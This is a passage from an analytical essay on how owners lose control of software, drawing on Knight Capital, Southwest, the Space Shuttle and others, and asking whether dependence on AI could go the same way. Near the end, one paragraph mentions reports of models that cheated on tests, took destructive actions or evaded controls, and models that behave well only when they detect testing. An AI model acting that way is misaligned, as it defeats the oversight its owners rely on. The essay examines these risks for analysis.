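Whether the owner had a ready alternative separates the cases best. Four of the five owners that lost two or more abilities had no alternative, while all eight that lost no abilities had at least a partial one. The number of functions the system carried is the next best feature. Four of the five systems in the first group carried many functions, compared with one of the eight in the second. Three of the five owners had no independent check, while none of the eight lacked one.

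Part of this is true by definition, because an owner with a ready alternative can stop or replace its software more easily. A fairer test counts only the abilities to check and change the software, which makes ten abilities for each group of five owners. The five owners without a ready alternative had lost four of the ten. The five with a "yes" for a ready alternative (the car lender, the compilers' users, the Hurricane Center, the hotels and the clinics) had lost one. In a similar test, owners without an independent check had lost six of their nine other abilities, compared with five of 21 for owners with a good one.

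Time to intervene is a less useful predictor. TSB and the airlines with MCAS had very little, but the Post Office had weeks to investigate each shortfall and mortgage lenders had years to look for another credit score. Redress can't be judged as a predictor from the totals, because half the cases have no clear entry for it or only a partial one.

Pairs of similar cases are more informative than totals. Outsiders can test both AMD's and Nvidia's graphics compilers, but Nvidia keeps its code secret, so only AMD's users can repair the compiler themselves. The car lender and the mortgage lenders could all compare the credit scores they used with repayments, but only the car lender could change its score freely, because no insurer or investor had built rules around it.

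Banks with old COBOL systems, like the Post Office, ran many services on code that few of their own staff understood, and had no replacement ready. But a bank has to refund its mistakes, so it learns from the kind of complaint that the Post Office dismissed. Redress may therefore matter to owners mainly because it gives them evidence of faults. It did not prevent the damage at TSB, where customers got their money back only afterwards.

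The two most closely matched cases are the Lion Air flight that crashed and the same plane's previous flight, which had the same fault but landed safely with a third pilot in the cockpit. Of the eight features, only how much attention the crew could spare may have differed between the two flights.

### Age, complexity and opacity

The age of software predicts little about whether its owners will lose control. TSB's platform was new, and its owner lost three abilities within days. Compilers and physics-based weather models have existed for decades, and their owners have kept control. Age can still do harm indirectly, when the people who understand a system retire and nobody replaces them.

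Complexity, in the sense of the size or difficulty of the code, is no better at predicting loss of control. Mortgage lenders could not stop using Classic FICO, a scorecard far simpler than an optimising compiler, yet programmers can switch compilers. MCAS was a small addition to a large aircraft. The number of jobs, organisations or rules that depend on the same system seems to matter more. An owner can still keep control of such a system, as Commonwealth Bank did at a cost of about A$1.1 billion.

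Opacity seems to be dangerous mainly when there is no independent check on the software. Nobody can fully explain why DeepMind's model predicts that a hurricane will head towards one coast and not another, but the National Hurricane Center can still score every forecast and switch the model off. Opacity did damage at the Post Office, where the main alternative to trusting Horizon was to ask its supplier, Fujitsu.

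### A rule to try on new cases

The three features that best separate the groups suggest a simple rule. An owner will lose at least two abilities if at least two of these are true: the owner has no independent check, the owner has no ready alternative, and the system carries many functions. The rule is right about 14 of the 16 cases. It wrongly predicts that banks with old code lost at least two abilities, and it fails to predict the loss in the MCAS case.

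That is weak evidence for the rule, because the rule came from the same cases. A guess that no owner ever loses two abilities would be right for 11 of them. Three cases that were not used to make the rule offer a better test.

### Knight Capital: the owner had its own code but no time

Knight Capital owned and maintained its order router, which did one job. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) shows that Knight had few safeguards in place when an abandoned function on one of the router's eight servers flooded the market with orders. No second technician had checked the update, which Knight installed over several days. Other groups at the firm had written procedures for installing code, but the router's group had none.

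In 45 minutes Knight acquired about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. The account that held these positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could block an order. If the positions grew steadily, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a stop linked to the limit would have acted almost immediately.

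Knight had the information it needed for an independent check on the router, because another part of its system detected that customers' orders were already complete. But that part did not pass the information to the router, and Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

The technicians then tried to undo the update by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem worse, because the abandoned function was still on those servers and incoming orders now triggered it there as well. Going back to an earlier version helps only if that version is safe under current conditions, and Knight's customers were by then sending orders that the old code misread.

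Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data from a weekend rehearsal of its disaster plans after the market opened on Monday. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted the system concerned and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. Similarly, when Knight reviewed its controls, it confirmed that the existing ones worked but never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

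The rule fails for Knight. The firm lacked an independent check, but its router had few functions and it had other routers, so the rule predicts that it would lose at most one ability. Instead, for 45 minutes, it could not check, usefully change or stop the router. Counting the other routers as substitutes is debatable, however, because it is unclear whether they could have taken over the work. If they could not, the rule's prediction would have been correct.

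Two features outside the rule fit Knight much better: people had no time to act, and nobody could reverse the trades. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. According to the SEC (2013), this was the first case under its market access rule. Knight's parent company merged with a competitor, GETCO, less than a year after the accident.

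### Southwest: the same software worked elsewhere

Southwest Airlines lost control of its crew schedules over several days. The December 2022 storm stopped most of its flights at Denver and Chicago Midway, its two largest airports, where a quarter of its flight crews start work. Watterson (2023) told a Senate committee in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* that crews generally work three days at a time. A crew that can't start on the first day also leaves gaps on the second and third.

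Southwest had two programs to deal with the gaps. One, which staff called "the Baker", rearranged aircraft and passengers but took little account of crews. The other, GE Aerospace's SkySolver, then had to match crews to flights, and its solutions could contradict the Baker's plan, according to Casey Murray, president of the pilots' union, in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (2023). He said that crews spent hours on hold trying to tell schedulers where they were, and that schedulers ended up assigning crews with pencil and paper. Southwest cancelled about 16,700 flights and flew 517 planes empty to get them to the right places.

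Watterson said that the software "didn't stop working", and in a narrow sense he was probably right. Suppose, to use invented figures, that schedulers can repair 300 crew assignments an hour. They can keep up with a storm that breaks 290 an hour, but if it breaks 330, the backlog grows by 720 a day and SkySolver works from increasingly outdated records. With the same software, a storm only 14 per cent worse turns a manageable day into a collapse.

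The same arithmetic explains why cancelling flights helped Southwest recover. On 26 December, the airline decided to cancel two-thirds of its flights for the next three days. In the example, that would cut new breakages from 330 to about 110 an hour, leaving schedulers free to clear 190 old ones an hour. They would clear a three-day backlog of 2,160 in under 12 hours. Schedulers working by hand could not run the whole airline, but they had a better chance with a third of it. Southwest returned to a full schedule on 30 December.

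Murray also said that other airlines used SkySolver during the same storm without trouble, and blamed Southwest's outdated procedures and poorly integrated systems. If he was right, the software alone did not cause the collapse. *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (2023), the transcript of the same hearing, records that the committee's chair, U.S. Senator Maria Cantwell, noted that many airlines had recovered quickly. The comparison is imperfect because airlines differ in their routes and in where the storm hit them. Murray was also criticising his members' employer, but his union had been warning about the scheduling technology since 2014, so his criticism was not just hindsight.

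Southwest, like Knight, had a smaller failure before its disaster. In October 2021, 14 months before its collapse, thunderstorms in Florida led to more than 2,200 cancelled flights and cost the airline $75 million. Knight's Monday morning loss came ten months before its accident. The eight features don't include how an owner responds to a smaller failure, but perhaps they should.

The rule works for Southwest. The airline had no alternative that could run at full scale, but SkySolver did one main job and crews could report where they were, however slowly. The rule therefore predicts that Southwest would lose at most one ability, and it lost only the ability to stop using the software and carry on. It kept some ability to change the software. CNN's *Senators grill Southwest about Christmas meltdown* (2023) reports that Watterson said fixes would go live on 10 February, about six weeks after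 the storm.

Southwest had days to respond where Knight had minutes, but the extra time did not protect it. Its control depended on whether staff could repair the schedule faster than the storm disrupted it. Passengers had some redress, but the U.S. Department of Transportation considered it too slow and imposed a $140 million penalty for late refunds, late information and poor customer service. Southwest paid only $24 million of that to the Treasury and received credit for the rest for compensating passengers and improving its operations.

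### The Space Shuttle: old, complex and well understood

The Space Shuttle flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011. Its main flight program had about 420,000 lines of code, written in a language created for the Shuttle, and controlled everything from the engines to the landing. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) reports that four computers ran identical copies of the program and compared results every 3 to 4 milliseconds. They could drop a computer whose results differed from the others'. This protected the crew from a broken computer but not from a mistake in the program, since all four would make the same mistake.

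NASA therefore had a different company, Rockwell, write a smaller backup program for the most dangerous parts of the flight. In September 1981, astronauts training for the second mission were simulating an emergency landing in Spain after engine failure when all four computers froze. A routine had restarted without resetting one of its values, and the program had jumped to an arbitrary place in its code. The crew switched to the backup, which took over.

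James Orr, who had worked on the Space Shuttle's flight software for decades, lists seven mistakes in it that flew and could have killed a crew (*Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, 2015). Four were present from the first launch. Engineers found two of the seven before the Challenger disaster of January 1986, which had nothing to do with software, and five during the pause in flights that followed. They found no more after flights resumed in 1988. Most of the mistakes would have taken effect only in a rare combination of events, such as a third engine failing within about half a second of a particular moment.

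Successful flights had concealed all this. SLDinfo's *Two Aerospace Eras Cross* stated that a software error had never endangered a crew, which is true only in the sense that the dangerous conditions never arose. When Challenger was lost, the software still contained more than 300 errors of all kinds that engineers found over the next 25 years. An owner with a perfect record may have good control or may have been lucky so far, and the Shuttle's first few years involved some of both.

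The software did become extremely reliable. In his 1996 article *They Write the Right Stuff*, the journalist Charles Fishman reported one error in each of the last three versions, and a total of 17 in the last 11. When engineers found an error, they removed it, looked for its cause, corrected the step in their process that had let it through, and searched the rest of the program for similar errors. NASA then tested each new version for six to nine months before it flew.

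NASA planned to end one of its independent checks on the Space Shuttle's software by October 1992. An outside firm did the work for $3.2 million a year, out of a total software budget of about $100 million. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) found that the process was "not adequate" without this check, and NASA kept it. This is the drift that Leveson described, except that someone outside the programme was asked to review the process before the cut took effect.

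The council also found weaknesses that would look damning if the Shuttle's software had failed. Staff passed on much of what they needed to know for their daily work by word of mouth, without documenting it. Contractors sometimes seemed to withhold information from their overseers. The safety office at headquarters did not routinely see reports of software problems. Staff turnover was also a problem, and was worst from 1993 to 1998, according to the NASA presentation *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) Success Legacy*.

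The rule also passes this test. The software handled a great many functions, but NASA had an independent check and a ready backup, so the rule predicts at most one lost ability. NASA could check and change the program, and the crew could switch to the backup by pressing a button. NASA never replaced the main program, which fitted only one kind of spacecraft. The former astronaut Mullane (2015) recalled that no crew ever pressed the button in flight, so the evidence that crews could stop the program comes from simulations.

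| Case | Independent check | Ready alternative | Few functions | Predicted losses | Actual losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | no | part | yes | 0 or 1 | 3 |
| Southwest | part | no | yes | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Space Shuttle | yes | yes | no | 0 or 1 | 1 |

The rule predicted two of three new cases correctly. Guessing that owners never lose two abilities would have been right just as often, so there is no evidence yet that the rule predicts new cases any better than that guess.

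The Shuttle and Knight cases suggest that an owner without time to think needs a response that is automatic or takes a single step. In June 1984 a Shuttle launch attempt ended on the pad. According to Orr, if the Shuttle had flown that day and a certain software error had struck, the crew would have had only four seconds to switch to the backup after the main program tried to release the booster rockets. That is far less time than Knight had, but NASA had decided in advance what the crew should do, built the backup and rehearsed using it. The idea fits Knight, TSB, MCAS and the Shuttle, but it came from those cases, so it still has to be tested on others.

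NASA's approach was also expensive. About 275 people looked after roughly two million lines of code, including the tools for building and testing the flight program. That is about one person for every 7,300 lines. At that rate, the Bank of New York Mellon would have needed about 47,000 people for its 343 million lines of COBOL. Most owners can afford this much care only for a small part of their software.

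### Are such accidents inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems with two properties, even when people are careful. The first is complex interaction, meaning parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can quickly see. The second is tight coupling, meaning one event follows another so fast or so rigidly that people can't step in. Small failures then combine, and operators make things worse because they misread what is happening.

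Knight's 45-minute failure fits this description closely. Nobody had planned for a new kind of order to trigger an old function, and the obvious repair spread the problem to seven more servers. Perrow's two properties also overlap with several of the eight features. Systems with many functions tend to have more complex interactions, and having little time and no way to undo mistakes are signs of tight coupling.

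Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity companies, which seemed to do better than Perrow would expect. These organisations trained constantly, treated small errors as warnings, kept spare people and equipment, and let whoever knew most about a problem take charge of it, whatever their rank. The Shuttle's software team did several of these things. Knight and Southwest did too little about the warnings they had from smaller failures.

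The two schools disagree most sharply about backups. The Berkeley group saw them as a source of safety, while Perrow warned that they add interactions of their own and can make people careless. The Shuttle supports both views. The backup rescued the simulated landing in 1981. But in 1983, engineers found a fault that could not have existed without a backup. The main program was sending the backup four guidance values in the wrong order, so the backup would have gone wrong as soon as a crew switched to it, even though the main program would have flown correctly. Engineers caught the fault before any flight.

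Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. No weapon had ever gone off by accident, which seemed to show that careful organisation worked. But Sagan found a series of alarming near misses in the records and concluded that Perrow had the better argument. Any "yes" in the tables above may hide similar near misses, because few of those owners have let a sceptical historian examine their records.

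Neither theory is easy to prove wrong. If a complex, tightly coupled system runs safely for 30 years, Perrow can say that its accident has not happened yet. If a careful organisation has an accident, its defenders can say that it had stopped being careful. Either side could cite NASA as evidence. In figures quoted by Orr, NASA later estimated that the risk of losing the Shuttle and its crew fell from 1 in 12 on the first flight to 1 in 90 near the end of the programme. The estimated risk from a software error during launch fell from 1 in 600 to 1 in 4,400. Care made the software about seven times safer, but disasters with other causes still destroyed two of the five Shuttles that flew in space.

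### What a proper test would need

Most of the failures in the tables are known because they reached a court, a regulator or the press, so it is impossible to tell how common each feature is among owners who never had trouble. If nine out of ten organisations have no ready alternative to their main software, about nine out of ten failures will involve an owner without one, even if having an alternative makes no difference.

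The features also tend to occur together. All three owners that lacked an independent check also lacked people who understood the system, and in all three cases the supplier held the evidence, so no calculation can show which of these three features mattered most. Even if each of the eight features were simply present or absent, there would be 256 possible combinations, and sixteen cases can cover at most sixteen of them.

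Hindsight is a worse problem, because whoever fills in the tables already knows the outcome of each case. If a software error had destroyed a Shuttle, the National Research Council's criticisms would have led to several more entries of "no" for the Shuttle. A statistical test would hide this weakness behind a precise number. Leaving aside the three owners that lost one ability, four of the remaining 13 had no ready alternative, and all four were among the five that lost the most. The probability of this happening by chance is 5 in 715, or 0.7 per cent, but that figure wrongly assumes that whoever coded the cases did not know the outcomes.

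A better study would start with a list of systems chosen without regard to whether they had failed, such as all the critical systems of a government or of the banks that one regulator supervises. One team would record the features now. Another team, without seeing those records, would measure the four abilities over the next ten years. The study would need to include near misses as well as disasters, so owners would have to report them in confidence, as pilots already do in several countries.

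The team could measure the abilities directly instead of waiting for a crisis. It could plant a known error in a test copy to see whether the owner notices, and time how long the owner takes to make a standard change. It could also request a planned shutdown of a few hours and a firm quote from another supplier to take over the work. Few owners would welcome all of these tests, and those who refused might be the ones with the most problems to hide.

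The study would also have to be large. Suppose 40 per cent of owners without a certain feature lose control within ten years, compared with 20 per cent of those with it. The study would need about 80 owners in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. The 69 American government systems that GAO scored would be too few to test even one feature.

A regulator could get stronger evidence sooner by deliberately changing one feature. Suppose it required banks to rehearse leaving their main supplier and randomly chose which banks had to start two years before the others. The difference between the groups would show what the rehearsals achieved because random selection, unlike a comparison of famous failures, would spread the better-managed banks across both groups.

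## How far do these cases bear on dependence on AI systems?

Some writers on AI risk fear that whole societies could lose control much as software owners have, through a series of decisions that each seemed sensible. Their argument has four steps:

1. Organisations adopt AI because it works better than the alternatives, and those that hold back fall behind.
2. Their dependence grows as AI takes on more of the work.
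3. People lose the ability to check the AI, replace it or work without it.
4. This happens across most of society at about the same time, so no part is left that could correct the others.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect firms with strict human oversight to lose out to firms without it, and people to stop learning skills that AI seems likely to take over. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use "irreversible entanglement" for a late stage of growing dependence on AI, when people no longer have the skills to take the work back and switching the AI off would destroy their livelihoods.

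Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that dependence can make an off switch too disruptive to use, but they don't think this is inevitable, because independent fallbacks, staff who keep their expertise and rehearsed transitions make stopping less disruptive. They care about whether people can take a task back in practice, whatever their formal rights.

The software cases can test only part of this argument, because Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about people in general, not owners. In their account, the economy serves people largely because it needs them. About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI did most of the work, people would have less influence as workers, customers and taxpayers. This could happen even if every owner could still check, change, stop and replace its software.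 Similarly, landlords may have gained from RealPage at their tenants' expense. None of the earlier cases tests whether people would lose influence in this way, because all the organisations still needed them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI.

The cases are most useful for judging the third step, and there is now some direct evidence on it from people who program with AI.

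### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double code changes per developer within a year. By April 2026 the average had risen from 21.2 changes a month to 44.3, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of changes as written by AI.

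AI may not have caused all of that growth. When He and colleagues compared developers who used AI with co-workers in the same months, they attributed an increase of about 46 per cent to AI. As developers used AI more, the gain grew, and spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. This fits the first two steps of the argument, although AI is not superior everywhere. In an earlier trial that He and colleagues cite, experienced open-source developers worked 19 per cent more slowly with AI.

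Human review did not keep up. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that an AI program reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

These percentages understate the shift, because the total number of code changes more than tripled. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026, and the number with no human reviewer rose from about 11 to about 99. Reviewers commented on more changes too, about 65 compared with 39, but the total grew faster.

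The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that the measure misses many defects and is a poor guide to how easy the code will be to maintain. Somebody has to notice a fault before undoing the change that caused it. Knight Capital's broken function did no harm for seven years, so the measure would not have picked it up.

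The company therefore produced more with less human review. Its AI reviewers may have made up for that, but only if they catch the mistakes its AI programmers make. The company could test this by planting errors in some changes and counting how many get through review.

This company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so it may not be typical. But *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes that people made with AI also closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that AI writes at least 75 per cent of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

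### Do people understand code that AI wrote for them?

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) asked 35 students, academics and developers to write one short piece of code alone and another with an AI chatbot. They then planted errors in both pieces, and in a third that the participants had never seen, and asked the participants to find the errors.

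| Code | Errors found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Using AI saved participants about ten minutes of programming and added only half a minute to checking the result. But they missed 20 per cent of the errors in code they had written with AI, compared with 11.5 per cent in code they had written without it.

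The bigger gap is between code people had asked an AI to write and code they had never seen. Someone who writes the requests and fits the answers together evidently learns a good deal about the result. A developer who supervises many AI agents at once may learn much less, which would make the result more like code they had never seen. The exercises were also very short, and participants looked for the errors in the same session, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have remembered a year later.

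In a second experiment, 54 computer science students built a web game similar to noughts and crosses. The experiment compared an AI agent that edited the code directly with a chatbot that gave only general snippets, so students using the chatbot had to write most of the code themselves. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, found that students with the agent finished faster and built better games, but scored much lower on questions about their own code.

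All the students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better because they started from a better game, but among students whose first games were equally good, those who had used the chatbot did better. Students still preferred the agent, although they reported understanding their code less. Naur's group B had a similar problem, as it started with excellent compiler code but did not know how to extend it.

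How people use AI seems to have a large effect on how well they later work without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI improved people's work but made them worse at working without it afterwards. The average person who had used AI scored below about two-thirds of those who had not. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. In a smaller trial, with 211 participants, access to AI instead raised later unaided test scores, particularly among those who had used it to explain concepts.

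AI's ability to explain code is also the best argument against the fear that nobody will understand it. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of the developers surveyed used AI to understand proposed changes or guide their review. If a good explanation is always available, developers may not need to remember much about the code, just as they don't need to know how a compiler works.

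But people have to ask for the explanation. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), an experiment on changing existing code, the AI assistant Copilot improved participants' results without improving their understanding. One participant passed all 13 tests of the finished code but scored 5 out of 13 on understanding it. An explanation is also a poor check if it comes from the model that wrote the code, much as the Post Office learned little by asking Fujitsu whether Horizon worked.

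AI has also helped less with old code so far, at least at the company that He and colleagues studied. Using AI raised developers' output by 44 per cent in projects created since 2022. In older projects the gain was about 12 per cent, which could have been due to chance. The data end in April 2026, and newer models may do better.

Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors check what staff understand by picking a piece of work and asking the people responsible to explain it without AI. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. Such audits would measure what Naur called a theory of the program, though staff might learn to prepare for the auditors' usual questions.

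### How easily firms change models

The old cases look less relevant to how quickly AI systems can be replaced. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models, took up new models within weeks, and that many apps used several at once. The company in He and colleagues' study began using the coding tool Claude Code in July 2025 and had dropped an earlier one, Cursor, by February 2026, which is faster than any bank has changed its core system.

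Most firms don't use this freedom much. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that more firms were trying several models but most still relied mainly on one. According to industry figures in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), only 11 per cent of business teams changed supplier in a year, while 66 per cent moved to a newer model from a supplier they already had. Yet OpenAI's share of business spending on these models fell from 50 per cent in 2023 to 27 per cent in 2025. Its share could fall despite little switching because firms tend to add suppliers without leaving the old ones.

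Price differences have not led many customers to switch either. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites data from mid-2025 in which closed models, which only their suppliers control, handled about 80 per cent of the text on OpenRouter. Closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens (short pieces of text), while open models that performed about 90 per cent as well cost $0.23. Customers may have been locked in, or may have thought the better performance was worth the price. But at least one start-up, Lindy, reportedly moved all its work from Anthropic's Claude to the cheaper DeepSeek.

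Part of the cost of switching suppliers comes from a firm's stored history. A supplier can keep a processed copy of a long conversation and charge much less to continue it. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared two suppliers using a history of 200,000 tokens. The first request to the new supplier cost about 26 times as much as another request to the old one. Once the new supplier has its own copy, the firm gets the discount there too. The extra charge is therefore a one-time cost of leaving, and it is small compared with the cost of moving a bank's accounts.

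Executives disagree about how hard switching would be. IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk* reports that 71 per cent of 1,000 executives surveyed for IBM expected difficulty changing their main AI supplier or model. In a survey by the software company Zapier, 89 per cent thought they could switch within a month, according to eCommerceNews' *Zapier survey warns of AI vendor lock-in in enterprises* (2026), but 74 per cent said that losing their main supplier would disrupt or stop daily operations. Zapier adds that firms that had tried to switch "tell a different story" from the optimists, though it sells tools meant to make switching easier.

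None of this shows that a firm could manage without AI. Having three suppliers protects a firm well if one raises its prices, but it doesn't help if all three models make the same mistake, or if the firm's staff can no longer maintain the code that the models wrote.

### Ways in which AI could be worse

Most of the old systems did a limited set of jobs for one organisation. When Southwest's crew scheduling collapsed, many other airlines recovered quickly. AI models are general, so a firm can use one model for many jobs, and its competitors can use the same model.

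Suppose a firm uses a separate program for each of 20 jobs, and each program fails on one day in 100, independently of the others. At least five will fail on the same day about once in 2,000 years. If all 20 jobs depend on one model that fails equally often, they will fail together three or four times a year. A second supplier solves most of this problem if the firm can switch at once and the two suppliers fail independently, because both would fail on the same day about once in 27 years.

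Classic FICO is the closest precedent for dependence on AI, because a whole industry relied on one score and, even though the score was simple, needed years and a regulator to begin moving away from it. A regulator could help with AI too, provided it did not depend on the same models.

AI also changes much faster than the old systems did. He and colleagues count three major model releases between September 2025 and February 2026. A firm that spends six months testing a model may finish after its staff have moved to the next one. Lenders, by contrast, had decades of results for a single credit score. A supplier can also withdraw an old model or change its terms. But a firm that changes models every few months gets regular practice at switching, which the Post Office never had.

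The least familiar danger is that an AI system might act on goals of its own. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports of models that cheated on tests, took destructive actions or got around the controls on them. These reports don't establish how often this happens in ordinary business use. But they weaken the comparison with compilers and weather models, because a compiler makes the same mistake whether or not anyone is testing it. If an AI system behaved well only when it detected a test, even years of excellent scores wouldn't show its owner how it behaves the rest of the time.

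The argument from software history doesn't depend on this danger, however, since Horizon had no goals. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control without the AI gaining any, and that systems far short of superintelligence can cause this loss.

### What can be observed so far

The studies above provide evidence on some of the eight features used to compare the older cases, but each leaves something important out.

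| Feature | What the studies cover | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | Share of changes that people review | Whether AI reviewers share the AI author's blind spots |
| People who understand the system | Short programming exercises | Staff's grasp of a large firm's own systems |
| Ready alternative | Use of several suppliers | Ability to work with no AI |
| Ability to undo | Share of changes reverted | Cost of removing AI-written code years later |
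| Time to intervene | Nothing direct | How fast staff notice and stop a faulty agent |
| Few functions | Executives' guesses about disruption | How many jobs depend on the same model |
| Evidence of errors | Nothing direct | What records a firm can get without its supplier |
| Redress | Nothing direct | Whether people harmed by errors can get them corrected |

Firms could fill some of these gaps now, for example by listing every job that would stop if a particular model did. Loss of skill is harder to observe because it takes time. Banks lost their understanding of old code as a generation of programmers retired. When He and colleagues' study ended, AI had been writing most of the company's code for less than a year, and most of the developers had presumably learned to program without it. Bainbridge's point about the first operators of automated plants applies to them too, so their success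 is little evidence of how their successors will do.
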